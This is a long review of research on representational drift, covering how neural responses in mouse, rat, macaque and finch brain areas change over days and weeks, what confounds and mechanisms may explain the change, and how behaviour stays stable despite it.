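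The piriform response to an odour drifted about as fast when the odour had been paired with a foot shock as when it had not. Five mice received a shock along with one odour and smelled another odour without a shock. For the rest of the experiment, they retreated from the first odour but not from the second. The response to the shock-paired odour still changed by 1.2 degrees a day, compared with 0.9 for the odour presented without a shock and 1.0 for neutral odours. These differences were not statistically significant, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the shock-paired odour ran from 0.7 to 1.8 degrees, so the experiment can't exclude a moderate effect in either direction. It does show that a learned reaction to an odour can persist while the piriform response to that odour changes.

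Daily exposure slowed the drift to 0.4 degrees a day, compared with 0.9 for unfamiliar odours, but only while the exposure continued. In another group, exposure stopped after 16 days, and responses to the familiar odours then drifted at 1.0 degree a day, the same rate as responses to unfamiliar ones. *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex*, however, cites studies of hippocampal place cells in which experience made their tuning less stable.

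The olfactory bulb's output changes much less. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports that mitral cells, which carry this output, had relatively stable responses over months in both awake and anaesthetised mice. Much of the drift therefore probably arises after signals leave the bulb, though nobody has established how much the cortex adds to the changes in its input.

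### Vision, where the answer depends on the stimulus

The rate of drift in olfactory cortex depends little on the chemistry of the odour, according to *Representational Drift and Learning-Induced Stabilization in the Olfactory Cortex* (2024). In the visual cortex, drift depends strongly on the stimulus. This may explain why earlier studies found that area so stable, since most of them used gratings, patterns of parallel stripes that move across a screen.

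Marks and Goard (2021), in *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex*, imaged the primary visual cortex (V1) of 12 mice about once a week for five to seven weeks. In each session, the mice saw gratings at 12 orientations eight times and then a 30-second film of natural scenes 30 times. About 20 percent of the neurons responded to both the gratings and the film, so the researchers could compare the stability of the two responses in the same cells.

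They measured change with a *representational drift index*:

RDI = (r_within − r_between) / (r_within + r_between)

Here r_within is the correlation between a neuron's responses on different trials of the same session, and r_between is the correlation between its responses on trials from different sessions. If both are 0.6, the index is 0 and the response has not changed. If r_between falls to 0.3, the index rises to 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33, and to 1 if r_between is 0. Dividing by the sum keeps a noisy neuron from looking stable merely because both its correlations are low.

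The index was higher for the film than for the gratings in every later session, and for most mice the film's index kept rising over the weeks. Orientation preferences hardly changed. Among neurons that preferred an orientation in the first session, 96 percent shifted by no more than one step in the series of 12 over four to six weeks. The researchers also identified each moment in a stimulus when a neuron responded reliably. About 73 percent of these responses to gratings had the same strength in the last two sessions as in the first two, compared with 54 percent for the film. Around two-thirds of the film responses that changed had weakened, and the rest had grown stronger.

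Marks and Goard then tested possible causes of this difference. The film ran continuously while grey screens separated the gratings, so they cut the film into two-second pieces and showed the gratings without breaks. Responses to the film still drifted more than responses to the gratings. The same was true in three mice that saw the stimuli only on the first day and again 42 days later, so the difference did not depend on weekly viewing. In two other mice, they scrambled the film to make its shapes unrecognisable while preserving simpler image properties. Responses to the scrambled film drifted about as much as responses to the original, so the complexity of natural scenes does not seem to be the cause either.

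Marks and Goard suggest that the wiring of V1 may explain the difference. Neurons that prefer the same orientation are strongly connected to each other, and these connections may keep their responses to gratings stable. Neurons that happen to fire at the same moment in a film probably have fewer such connections. This remains a hypothesis, and three of the 12 mice showed little or no difference between the stimuli.

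Deitch, Rubin and Ziv (2021), in *Representational drift in the mouse visual cortex*, found that responses to films change even within minutes. They analysed public recordings from the Allen Institute, which cover six visual areas in hundreds of mice. One set is calcium imaging of nearly 60,000 neurons, with three sessions per mouse on different days. The other is electrode recordings of nearly 100,000 units from 58 mice, each recorded in a single session.

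The team separated two kinds of change that a single similarity score would mix together. They correlated the cells' overall activity levels between two showings of the film to detect changes in how active each cell was. They also correlated each cell's time course in one showing with its time course in the other to detect changes in when it responded, which leaves out any change in overall strength. Both correlations fell over successive showings within a session, though the time-course correlation fell only modestly. Across days, activity levels became clearly less alike as the interval grew, while the time courses showed only a modest trend.

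With gratings, activity levels again changed over tens of minutes, but in most areas tuning did not, which helps to reconcile Deitch and colleagues' results with Marks and Goard's. Marks and Goard's index also uses correlations within each neuron, so their finding that grating responses are stable applies to what the cells prefer, not necessarily to how strongly they fire. Tuning for films changed less in Deitch and colleagues' data, perhaps only because the observation period was shorter.

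Activity levels also became less alike over time when nothing was on the screen. Deitch and colleagues take this as a sign that the cells' excitability was changing. *Long-term stability of cortical ensembles* seems to report the opposite for visual cortex, finding robust stability over weeks with and without a visual stimulus. But it measured which cells tend to be active together, and cells can remain active together while firing more or less strongly.

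Both studies found drift in inhibitory as well as excitatory neurons, and no significant difference in drift between cortical layers. Both teams also measured pupil size and found that shifts in arousal could not explain the drift.

### Movement, song and faces

Results from the motor cortex conflicted for years. The review *Variance and invariance of neuronal long-term representations* describes how some researchers found that the preferred directions of single neurons kept changing while monkeys made practised reaching movements, whereas others found much less change in a similar task. Part of the disagreement may come from measurement noise, which strongly affects estimates of a neuron's preferred direction.

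Jensen, Kadmon Harpaz and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term stability of single neuron activity in the motor system*, tried to remove several sources of false drift. They trained six rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, for a water reward. Each rat developed its own sequence of movements and repeated it for weeks. The rats lived in the training boxes, where conditions hardly varied, and electrodes recorded their neurons continuously, so the researchers could follow cells without gaps between sessions. Three rats had electrodes in the motor cortex and three in the dorsolateral striatum, a deeper structure that rats need to perform this skill.

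For each neuron, the researchers plotted its firing over the course of the movement on each day and correlated these plots between days. They then fitted an exponential curve:

ρ = β e^(−t/τ)

Here ρ is the correlation between two days, t is the number of days between them, and β is the correlation at t = 0. The time constant τ is the number of days the correlation takes to fall to about 37 percent of β, so a larger τ means a more stable neuron. Among all neurons recorded for at least four days, the median τ was 87 days in the striatum and 29 days in the motor cortex.

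Jensen and colleagues argue that these figures are too low. Hunger, hormones and motivation vary over hours or days but return to their usual levels. Such a swing looks like the start of a lasting change in a five-day recording but averages out over five weeks. Neurons recorded for longer appeared more stable, and by extrapolating this trend, they estimated time constants of 103 days for the striatum and 75 days for the motor cortex. The argument is sound, but the motor cortex estimate relies heavily on one animal, which supplied 135 of the 148 neurons.

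Some of the remaining change followed the rats' behaviour. Their success at the task was constant, but the paths of their forelimbs slowly shifted. When the movement changed more from one day to the next, the neural activity also tended to change more, with average correlations of 0.30 in the striatum and 0.25 in the motor cortex. The researchers then simulated neurons whose activity depended only on the recorded movements, in a way that never changed. These gave similar correlations of 0.38 and 0.22. The real neurons therefore behaved much as one would expect if the relation between activity and movement were fixed. (Rats need the motor cortex to learn this task but not to perform it afterwards, so the stability there may partly reflect steady signals from other areas.)

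The same neurons were also stable during the "wet dog shake", a movement that rats do not have to learn. The median time constants were 102 days in the striatum and 75 in the motor cortex.

Lu, Stealey and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term neuron tracking reveals balance of stability and plasticity in functional properties*, recorded for longer and found more change. They followed neurons in the motor and premotor cortex of two macaques for 113 and 105 days. The shapes of the neurons' spikes stayed the same, but their directional tuning and the intervals between their spikes could shift gradually. The monkeys moved a cursor through a brain-machine interface, which converts the activity of some recorded neurons directly into cursor movement. Jensen and colleagues caution that such interfaces bypass the brain's own route from activity to movement, which could affect stability. The tracking method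 may also exaggerate the change. To allow for gradual changes in spike shape, it assigns a recording to a neuron if the recording resembles any one already assigned to that neuron, so a series of small differences could lead to two cells being counted as one.

Birdsong provides one of the clearest cases of stability. Katlowitz, Picardo and Long (2018) used two-photon imaging to follow neurons in a song-producing area of the zebra finch brain for several weeks. The number and timing of the neurons' bursts during the song stayed nearly identical. Adult zebra finches sing a single song, and this area is devoted to it, whereas a rat's motor cortex takes part in many behaviours. However, Driscoll and colleagues cite an earlier study of the same area that found a mixture of stable and changing activity.

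Neural activity can be stable in vision as well as movement. In macaques, neurons in a patch of visual cortex that responds selectively to faces kept nearly the same responses for weeks and months, in some cases a year. Experimenters also trained monkeys to recognise individual people and monkeys from pictures in which the distinguishing features were faint. The animals became more sensitive to these features, but the neurons' preferences changed very little, even during intensive training. These neurons lie several stages beyond V1, so visual representations can be stable even far from the sense organs.

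### Which comparisons hold up?

| Area | Species | Interval | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus (CA1) | Mouse | 30 days | Chance that a place cell is a place cell again | About 15%, usually with the same field |
| Hippocampus | Bat | Weeks | Activity on repeated flight paths | Largely stable |
| Posterior parietal cortex | Mouse | About 20 days | Whether an old model still predicts a cell's activity | More cells lost or switched their relationship than kept it |
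| Piriform cortex | Mouse | 32 days | R² between odour responses | 0.08, from 0.94 within a day |
| V1, gratings | Mouse | 4–6 weeks | Preferred orientation | Within one step for 96% of tuned cells |
| V1, gratings and film | Mouse | 5–7 weeks | Share of responses with unchanged strength | 73% for gratings, 54% for film |
| Six visual areas, film | Mouse | Minutes to days | Correlations of activity levels and time courses | Both fall, activity levels more clearly |
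| Motor cortex | Rat | Weeks | Time constant of the correlation between days | About 75 days, by extrapolation |
| Dorsolateral striatum | Rat | Weeks | Time constant of the correlation between days | About 103 days, by extrapolation |
| Motor and premotor cortex | Macaque | About 15 weeks | Tuning and intervals between spikes | Gradual shifts in some properties |
| Song area | Zebra finch | Several weeks | Number and timing of bursts | Nearly identical |
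| Face-selective cortex | Macaque | Up to a year | Responses to faces | Very little change |

Comparisons of drift are safest within one experiment that uses the same measure and intervals. In such comparisons, V1 responses to films drift more than V1 responses to gratings, and responses to familiar odours drift less than responses to unfamiliar ones while daily exposure continues. CA3 activity is more stable than CA1 activity from one day to the next.

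Comparisons between experiments are much weaker, because the numbers in the table measure different things. One can try to put the piriform and motor results on a common scale by taking the square root of R², which is a correlation. In the piriform cortex, it fell from about 0.97 to 0.28 over 32 days, leaving about 29 percent of the starting value. Over the same period, a rat's motor cortex would keep about 65 percent with a time constant of 75 days, but only 33 percent with the median of 29 days that Jensen and colleagues obtained before extrapolating. They have a good reason for preferring the higher figure, but the motor cortex looks far more stable than the piriform cortex only if that figure is used. Even on this common scale, the piriform figure compares responses across many cells and odours, while the motor figure compares the timing of one cell's firing during a movement.

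The animals also differed in experience. The rats practised their movement throughout the recordings, while most of the piriform measurements used odours that the mice smelled every eighth day. Daily exposure cut the rate of drift in piriform cortex by more than half, so practice may explain some of the difference between areas. It can't explain all of it, because Driscoll and colleagues' mice performed their task almost every day and the activity of their parietal cells still changed.

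The evidence is good enough to reject a simple ranking in which areas close to sensation or movement are always the most stable. Driscoll and colleagues suggested that these areas may need stable activity, while areas that link sensation and movement benefit from flexibility. The rat and songbird results fit this proposal, but the piriform cortex receives signals directly from the olfactory bulb and drifts severely. Deitch and colleagues also found that V1 was less stable than the visual area LM, which receives input from V1, at every timescale they examined. They saw the same order in the thalamus within a session, where the LGN, which relays signals from the eyes to V1, drifted faster than a higher visual region. A fuller ranking would require recordings from many areas with the same measure, intervals and amount of exposure. The Allen Institute recordings come closest, but they cover only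 part of the brain, and each mouse in the imaging set had just three sessions.

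## Is drift real, and what causes it?

Researchers who report drift assume that the animal was in much the same state both times it met the same stimulus. But a mouse that sees a film again a month later may be running faster, looking at another part of the screen or paying less attention. Each of these affects brain activity, so a slow shift in any of them could look like drift even if no connection in the brain had changed.

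### How behaviour can pass for drift

Sadeh and Clopath (2022), in *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift*, examined this possibility in the Allen Institute's public collection of recordings, which Deitch and colleagues had used to document drift in the visual cortex. They used electrode recordings from mice that watched the same 30-second film in two blocks more than an hour apart. For every pair of showings, they correlated the activity vectors in V1 and compared the mouse's running speed and pupil size (a rough sign of arousal). The more pupil size differed between two showings, the less similar the responses were.

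Responses stayed fairly stable in mice whose behaviour was steady and drifted most in mice whose pupils had changed most. If the passing of an hour had caused the drop, all the mice should have shown similar drift. The relation between behavioural change and drift across mice was weaker in the second of the two datasets, where the blocks were longer and behaviour also varied within them.

What an experimenter sees depends on how behaviour affects the neurons. Suppose three neurons respond to one frame of the film with (4, 1, 1) spikes while the mouse sits still. If running doubles every response, the vector becomes (8, 2, 2), which points in the same direction, so the angle between the two vectors is 0. If running instead adds six spikes to the second neuron whatever is on the screen, the vector becomes (4, 7, 1). The angle from the original vector is now 46 degrees, although the film's own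 contribution hasn't changed.

Sadeh and Clopath tested whether behaviour multiplies a neuron's response to the film or adds activity to it. If behaviour multiplies the response, the neurons that respond most reliably to the film should also be the ones that arousal affects most. They found no such relation, so the data fit addition better. If behaviour does add activity, an analysis that looks only at the film would mistake that activity for a change in the response to the film.

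In the hippocampal area CA1, the similarity between activity vectors fell from one block to the next much as it did in V1. Yet CA1 cells had, on average, no reliable response to the film, so there was hardly any representation of it that could have drifted.

The mice's pupil size and running also increased significantly between the two film blocks but not between the two grating blocks. Some of the difference that Marks and Goard found between the two stimuli may therefore come from behaviour. In their data, too, mice whose pupils shrank more over the weeks showed more drift. But behaviour can't account for the whole difference, because when Sadeh and Clopath compared moments at which behaviour had barely changed, average activity was still more stable for gratings than for films.

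Sadeh and Clopath analyze two blocks from a single day, too few time points to show whether a change accumulates. They do not rule out slow plasticity over days or weeks.

Gaze is harder to control than running, and many experiments on mice leave it out or reduce it to an average pupil position. Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026), in *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, measured gaze in people. Fourteen adults came to six sessions over about three weeks and looked freely at photographs for five seconds each. Some photographs appeared in every session. The researchers mapped where the person looked during each viewing, and compared maps by calculating how far the weight in one would have to move to turn it into another. Maps differed more when the sessions were further apart, and people's gaze became more concentrated as the photographs grew familiar.

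The researchers then dimmed the parts of each photograph that the person had looked at less, and gave the dimmed photographs to CORnet-S, an artificial network modelled on the primate visual system. The network's weights never changed, but its activity for a given photograph differed more as the number of sessions between viewings increased. Changes in where a person looks can therefore produce something that looks like drift, even in a fixed network.

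The experiment gives little evidence of how much real drift arises this way, because the trend in gaze was very small and nobody recorded the participants' brain activity. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance between gaze maps rose by 0.007 for each further session between them, and the gap between sessions explained about 0.1 percent of the variation in distance. Shuffling the gaze data showed that the trend was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004). It is also unclear how the result applies to mice, which lack a fovea, the small part of the human retina that gives sharp vision.

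In experiments on smell, changes in sniffing could similarly be mistaken for drift. Sadeh and Clopath suggest that mice may sniff differently as the weeks pass and they lose interest in the odours. A general change in sniffing would not easily explain why, in Schoonover and colleagues' mice, responses to familiar odours drifted less than responses to unfamiliar ones in the same sessions, but a change of interest in particular odours might.

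Attention is the most awkward confound because it may itself help keep representations stable. *Variance and invariance of neuronal long-term representations* describes recordings from mouse CA1 in which place cell maps were far more alike across sessions when the task required the animals to use spatial cues. Some reported drift could be a measurement problem if inattentive mice produce noisy maps, but it could also be real if attention helps to stabilize the map.

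### What remains when researchers control for behaviour

One response to the sceptics is to estimate the effect of behaviour and remove it. *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* does this for the preferred orientation of V1 cells, which running hardly affects. The researchers estimated how strongly each cell's activity depended on running and arousal, and multiplied this by how much the mouse's running and arousal had changed between sessions. When they left out the half of the orientation changes that behaviour could have affected most, the overall drift changed little.

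*Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* (Peters, Hope and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful measurement of drift. Six mice walked through a physical figure-of-eight maze in 13 or 14 sessions over 47 days. A robotic arm kept the microscope above each mouse's head as it moved, and the arm's sensors recorded position, speed, acceleration and the force with which the mouse pushed. The correlation between activity patterns at the same place in the maze was 0.47 for neighbouring sessions and 0.12 for the sessions furthest apart. An exponential fit gave a time constant of 9.5 sessions, or about 33 days.

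After the researchers removed the part of this decline that the behavioural measurements could predict, the time constant rose to 11.4 sessions, or about 40 days. By this estimate, measured behaviour accounts for roughly one-sixth of the rate of drift. The location of the drift also suggests that behaviour explains only a small part of it. Behaviour changed much more at some places in the maze than at others, but neural activity drifted at a similar rate everywhere, and it did not drift most where behaviour changed most.

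The correction covers only what the sensors measured, which did not include pupil size, gaze or whisker movement. The reward also moved from the left side of the maze to the right after the tenth session, so the task was not constant. One-sixth is therefore an estimate for gross movement, and the share for all behaviour could be larger.

A second response is to hold conditions constant from the start. Climer, Davoudi and colleagues (2025), in *Hippocampal representations drift in stable multisensory environments*, had mice run on a treadmill through a virtual maze. Screens surrounded each mouse, a cone over its nose supplied the same scent every day, and white noise masked other sounds. According to Live Science's *Memories aren't static in the brain*, the researchers could also compare only runs in which the mice moved at the same speed. Daniel Dombeck, who led the work, told Live Science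 he had been sure the drift would shrink.

Simmons (2025), in *Memories Of Places “Drift” In The Brain*, quotes a paper as reporting that 164 of 391 place cells (41.9 percent) had the same place fields on day 5 as on day 1. The researchers also deliberately varied conditions, such as screen brightness or scent strength. Differences in the surroundings or in behaviour had no detectable effect on the rate of drift.

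This is strong evidence that stray smells, sounds and differences in running speed do not cause hippocampal drift, but weaker evidence against a role for the animal's internal state. A treadmill and a nose cone do not control how alert, thirsty or bored a mouse is, and boredom may well build up over days in a virtual maze that never changes. Finding "no detectable effect" also does not rule out a small one.

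How much apparent drift a confound explains depends on the confound and the timescale. Changes in running and arousal explain a large part of the drop in similarity between neural responses to two showings of a film an hour apart, so anyone who reports drift within a day should correct for them. Over weeks, they seem to explain a minor part. Uncontrolled sights, smells and sounds explain little or nothing in CA1. There are no comparable figures for gaze, sniffing and attention because the main experiments did not track them closely enough. *Automated long-term recording and analysis of neural activity in behaving animals* reports that cells in the motor cortex and striatum of rats responded differently to movement depending on whether the animals were eating, exploring or engaged in repetitive behaviour. Within any one of these states, a cell's response to movement stayed stable for at least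 20 days, so mixing states could create most of the apparent drift in these areas.

### An experiment that reduces drift

Controlling for confounds can only show that drift remains after those controls. A more direct approach is to change something inside the brain and see whether the drift changes too.

In *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2026) inhibited granule cells in mice that were repeatedly running through familiar virtual environments. Granule cells are the main cells of the dentate gyrus, a region near the hippocampus's entrance. They send signals to CA3, which sends signals to CA1, and neuroscientists think they help an animal tell similar experiences apart. The researchers recorded from CA1 and found that the inhibition markedly reduced drift there.

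An earlier version of the paper, *Complementary regulation of memory flexibility and stabilization by dentate gyrus granule cells*, describes how the researchers gave the chosen cells an artificial receptor so that a drug could inhibit only those cells. Inhibiting granule cells made CA1's maps more stable in familiar environments but not in new ones. Inhibiting mossy cells, another type of cell in the dentate gyrus, made maps less stable in new environments but not in familiar ones. A drug that reduced activity everywhere would be unlikely to produce such opposite effects.

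GoodSmith and colleagues also found that the drift clustered around the transitions between episodes (separate experiences of the same environment) rather than building up steadily during each one.

Inhibiting granule cells, which lie outside CA1, reduced drift in CA1, so the drift cannot come only from slipping images, mismatched cells or random changes inside CA1's own cells. Nor does it accumulate at a constant rate, because it clusters between episodes. A mouse's arousal also changes most when one episode ends and another begins, so arousal could still drive the drift, but it would have to act on CA1 largely through the granule cells.

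The experiment does not show how the granule cells produce the drift. They may trigger changes in CA1's connections at the start of each episode, or their own activity may differ from one episode to the next and CA1 may inherit the difference. In the second case, the cause of the drift is further upstream and still unknown. The result also applies only to the hippocampus. Drift in piriform or visual cortex may be unrelated to the dentate gyrus.

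### Time or experience?

Theories about the cause of drift fall into four groups, and they lead to different expectations.

| Candidate cause | What changes | What one would expect |
|---|---|---|
| Synaptic turnover | Connections form and disappear whatever the animal does | Drift accumulates with time, even without experience, and has no obvious limit |
| Continued learning | Connections change as the animal practises old things and learns new ones | More experience brings more drift, and learning elsewhere may add to it |
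| Changes of excitability | Cells become easier or harder to activate while connections stay fixed | A cell's responses to all stimuli change together, and its tuning shifts only so far |
| Separation of episodes | A circuit makes the activity differ between similar experiences | Drift clusters between episodes and depends on that circuit |

Most drift experiments cannot separate the effects of time and experience, because every session adds both. Lee and Brandon (2023) make this point about the 2013 hippocampal recordings, in which similarity fell from session to session. Two experiments from 2023 separated the two factors.

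Khatib and colleagues (2023), in *Active experience, not time, determines within-day representational drift*, varied how long mice spent moving through an environment and how long they waited between visits on the same day. CA1 drifted more the longer the mice spent actively moving, regardless of the total time between visits. Geva, Deitch and colleagues, in *Time and experience differentially affect distinct aspects of hippocampal representational drift*, followed mice over weeks in two familiar environments, one of which they visited more often. Changes in how active each cell was depended mainly on the passage of time, while changes in where each cell fired depended mainly on experience. Drift in CA1, when measured by a single similarity score, therefore combines at least two processes.

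The results of Khatib and colleagues seem to conflict with those of GoodSmith and colleagues. If drift grows with the time an animal spends exploring, we would expect it to build up during episodes, not between them. Both results could be right if a longer experience leads to a larger jump at the next transition between episodes, but neither experiment tested this.

The relation between experience and drift varies across brain areas. *A persistent prefrontal reference frame across time and task rules* compared mice that performed a task daily for a week with similar mice that took a week's break. Tuning in the prefrontal cortex changed by the same small amount in both groups, so elapsed time rather than practice seemed to drive the change. In the piriform cortex, daily exposure to an odour slowed the drift. Experience alone therefore can't explain drift in all three areas, since more experience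 goes with more drift in CA1, no difference in the prefrontal cortex and less drift in the piriform cortex.

### Does learning something new disturb what is old?

*Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* helps distinguish several ideas covered by the term "continued learning". On one view, the brain stores many memories in the same connections, so each new memory partly overwrites the old ones. On another, many sets of connections support a task equally well, and noise in learning moves the brain from one set to another. On a third, the brain keeps refining a skill after performance has levelled off, for example by activating fewer cells.

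*Novel off-context experience constrains hippocampal representational drift* (Elyasaf, Rubin and Ziv, 2024) reports that new experience slowed drift on a familiar track. The researchers recorded from the hippocampus of mice that ran on the track over several weeks and spent an hour in a new environment after each visit. The first view predicts the opposite, because if new memories overwrite old ones, an animal that learns more should drift more.

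Elyasaf and colleagues propose that different memories occupy different areas of the space of possible activity patterns. In their model, the pattern for the familiar track can drift only until it nears an area that another memory occupies, so each new memory leaves it less room. Their data are consistent with this model but do not test it. Novelty might also have helped in some other way, such as by strengthening the memory of the track visit just before.

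Whatever the explanation, the result is a serious problem for the overwriting view, at least for the hippocampus and for experiences as different as a track and a new environment. Driscoll and colleagues' data also count against that view, since parietal activity in two mice did not drift noticeably faster from day to day while they learned new wall patterns. These results don't rule out the other two views, which attribute the change to practicing the familiar task itself. Those views also fit the finding that experience drives changes in where CA1 cells fire. Artificial networks that drift during continued training show that such mechanisms can produce drift, but not that the brain uses them.

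### Excitability without plasticity

A cell's excitability is how readily it fires in response to a given input. It varies over days for many reasons, including changes in the cell's proteins and signals from other brain areas. Haimerl and Machens showed why, when cells inhibit each other, a change in excitability can do more than make a cell's responses stronger or weaker overall.

In their simplest simulation, six neurons together track a two-dimensional signal, and each neuron responds most to its own preferred direction. When one neuron becomes less excitable, it fires less and so inhibits its neighbours less. The neighbours then fire more for signals in that neuron's direction, which shifts their preferences towards it. If the neuron falls silent, the neighbours compensate and the network still tracks the signal. An experimenter would see one cell stop firing and two others change their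 tuning, although no connection had changed.

A larger version with 2,592 neurons reproduced several experimental results, including the proportion of cells that gain or lose their responses and the falling correlations in the olfactory cortex. It also made a prediction that distinguishes this account from its rivals. If connections are fixed, a neighbour can shift a cell's preferred orientation by only a limited amount, so the shifts should cluster around zero and rarely approach the maximum of 90 degrees. When Haimerl and Machens let the connections change with some noise instead, the shifts had no limit and eventually spread evenly over all directions. Published data from the motor cortex look more like the clustered pattern, although recordings that lasted only weeks may have been too short to show an even spread.

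Some findings fit this account well. Deitch and colleagues saw activity levels change more than tuning, even with nothing on the screen. Geva and colleagues found that activity levels change with time alone, as one would expect if excitability drifts.

Other findings suggest that changes in excitability don't fully explain drift. A change in excitability affects the whole cell, so it should alter responses to all stimuli. Yet in the piriform cortex, the same cells drifted at different rates for familiar and unfamiliar odours. Part of the original pattern should also survive if the connections stay fixed and excitability fluctuates around an average. But in Peters and colleagues' data, the correlation was falling towards a floor of only 0.03.

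Climer and colleagues found that a place cell's excitability predicted its stability better than anything else they examined, with more excitable cells drifting less. Live Science reports that only about 5 to 10 percent of the recorded cells fired consistently in every round, and that these were the most excitable overall. This links excitability to stability but doesn't show that changes in excitability cause drift. Some of the relation could also come from the method, since cells that fire strongly are easier to detect and match across days. In the 2013 recordings, however, strongly active cells were no more likely to return than weakly active ones, so we can't assume this bias is general.

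A neuron's place in the network, as well as its excitability, seems to matter for how stable its tuning is. In *Information theoretic measures of neural and behavioural coupling predict representational drift*, Heiney, Józsa and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the recordings of Driscoll and colleagues and of Marks and Goard. For each pair of neurons, they calculated how much of the information about the maze or the stimulus was redundant, meaning that either neuron alone would supply it. Neurons that shared more information with the rest of the population had more stable tuning. Once the researchers had accounted for this, how strongly a neuron was tuned added little to the prediction of its stability.

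### Turnover and separation

Synaptic turnover is the oldest explanation for drift and still the hardest to test. Connections in the hippocampus turn over so quickly that it would be surprising if activity stayed the same. But even under a microscope, it is difficult to tell whether a synapse disappeared because of learning or would have disappeared anyway. *Learning reorganizes dendritic and stabilizes axon initial segment inhibitory synapses in CA1 pyramidal neurons* followed individual synapses in mice and found that a single session of fear learning changed how they appeared and disappeared.

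The mouse olfactory bulb gains new neurons throughout life. *Adult-neurogenesis allows for representational stability and flexibility in early olfactory system* presents a simulation in which the arrival of these neurons causes drift in the piriform cortex. When the new neurons' connections also changed with experience, responses to repeated odours became more stable, as they do in real mice. Of the accounts discussed here, only this one was built to explain both the drift and the stabilising effect of repeated exposure. Its weakness is that the bulb's output is much more stable than the cortex's responses, so small changes in the bulb would have to produce large ones in the cortex.

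The idea that drift separates similar episodes has the best experimental support of the four, but only in the hippocampus. Dombeck suggested to Live Science that drift might let the brain store many visits to one place as distinct memories. *Drift of neural ensembles driven by slow fluctuations of intrinsic excitability* models how this could work. Each time a memory is reactivated, the cells that are most excitable at the time join the group that represents it, so the group's membership indicates when each reactivation took place. The order of the reactivations could be read from the activity only if excitability varied by a moderate amount. Without variation, the groups were the same every day, and with too much, successive groups had too little in common. The model combines excitability with plasticity, which shows that these two causes of drift are compatible.

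GoodSmith and colleagues' findings fit the separation account in both timing and circuit, but behavioural evidence is missing. If drift keeps episodes apart, mice with inhibited granule cells should confuse one visit with another more often, and those that lose more drift should do so more. Until someone shows this, separating episodes could be a by-product of drift rather than its function.

All four causes therefore remain possible, though not everywhere and not in every form. Peters and colleagues imaged four cortical regions and found that they drifted at nearly the same rate, with time constants between 9.1 and 9.9 sessions. When one region changed more than expected in a session, the others tended to do so too, even after the researchers allowed for shared effects of behaviour. Independent random turnover in each region would not produce these shared changes. A cortex-wide signal might,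 and so might plasticity that spreads through the connections between regions. But a single microscope filmed all four regions at once, so a poor image on one day would also have made them seem to change together.

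## How can behaviour stay stable when the activity changes?

The animals in these experiments went on behaving as before despite the drift. Driscoll and colleagues' mice still turned the right way in the maze after most of their informative parietal cells had changed. If behaviour depends on an area whose activity drifts, the cells that receive this activity must still get something usable from it. The activity may drift in directions that do not affect those cells. The whole population's activity may rotate, which would preserve the relations among its patterns. Or the receiving cells may keep adjusting to their changing input. These explanations are compatible, and rotation also requires some adjustment by the receiving cells.

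### Change that the readout ignores

Suppose a receiving neuron adds up the activity that reaches it, with a weight for each connection:

y = w · x

Here x is the activity vector and w is the list of weights. If the activity changes by d, the output becomes

w · (x + d) = w · x + w · d

The output therefore stays the same whenever w · d = 0, meaning the change is perpendicular to the weights. In the earlier example, the activity of two neurons went from (6, 4) to (3, 7), so the change is d = (−3, 3). A cell that adds the two has weights (1, 1), so w · d = −3 + 3 = 0. A cell connected only to the first neuron has weights (1, 0), so its input falls by 3.

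If a thousand neurons feed ten linear readouts, their activity can change in 990 dimensions without affecting the readouts. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* describes theoretical work that calls these dimensions a "null coding space". When more neurons share a task, each one can change its tuning more without disturbing the output.

Even in a large population, random drift will eventually spoil the output unless something prevents drift along w or corrects the weights. If drift goes in random directions, about 1/√N of its length lies along w, where N is the number of neurons. With a thousand neurons this is only 3 percent, but the total change along w grows as the drift grows.

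An equal rise in every cell's activity would be the easiest change to handle, because it has no effect on a readout whose weights sum to zero. *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time* looked for such a uniform change in brain scans. Between sessions, some small blocks of cortex changed together while others changed in opposite directions, so a readout of human V1 would have to correct for more than a shared shift.

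The hippocampus provides better evidence that neural activity can drift without disrupting what it represents. In *The representation of context in mouse hippocampus is preserved despite neural drift*, five mice explored six enclosures over 32 days. Two enclosures had familiar shapes and the other four had shapes in between. The researchers compared the CA1 maps from every pair of sessions, then plotted each session as a point on a plane so that sessions with similar maps lay close together. In every mouse, the points varied with enclosure shape along one direction and with time along another. The two directions were roughly perpendicular, with angles between them of 85 to 100 degrees.

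The maps of the two familiar enclosures also drifted in similar directions, which differed by 4 to 24 degrees. If two patterns A and B both change by exactly d, the difference between them does not change at all:

(A + d) − (B + d) = A − B

A steering vector computed from the difference between the two patterns would then still work after the drift, even if a decoder with a fixed threshold failed because both patterns had shifted.

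The researchers then tried to identify the enclosure by finding the closest match among six sessions recorded on other days. Accuracy did not fall significantly even when at least 19 days separated the sessions, although the matches became weaker. This shows that the information about context remained. It doesn't show that a fixed weighted sum could read it, because choosing the closest match works as long as the right enclosure stays closest, even if all the patterns have moved far. The right angles are also less exact than they look, because the plot preserves only the rank order of the similarities and reduces hundreds of cells to two dimensions. The context code also changed somewhat, as the maps of the two familiar enclosures became more distinct over the month.

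A readout might also depend on when spikes arrive rather than how many arrive. Zhu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal coding carries more stable cortical visual representations than firing rate*, tracked 1,204 neurons in the visual cortex of five mice on 15 consecutive days, using electrodes one micrometre thick that bend with the tissue. They divided each response by its overall size so that their analysis would capture something other than firing rate. For each neuron, they then looked for the spike-timing patterns, over tens of milliseconds, that best distinguished the stimuli. Tuning based on three of these patterns changed less over a week than tuning based on firing rate, and the advantage was largest in the least reliable neurons.

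Some of this advantage may come from the method, because the researchers chose the timing patterns using trials from all 15 days, which favours patterns that happened to stay informative. In a stricter test, they fitted everything to the first seven days and decoded the next eight. Adding timing to firing rates reduced the errors for all four kinds of stimuli. For moving gratings, the average error in direction fell by 5 degrees, where guessing would give an error of 90 degrees. But timing slowed the growth of errors only for natural images and stationary gratings. *Firing rates in visual cortex show representational drift* reports a sharper contrast in six visual areas, where firing rates drifted between showings of a film while the relative timing of spikes across neurons stayed stable. Decoding by researchers can't show whether the brain's own cells use timing in this way.

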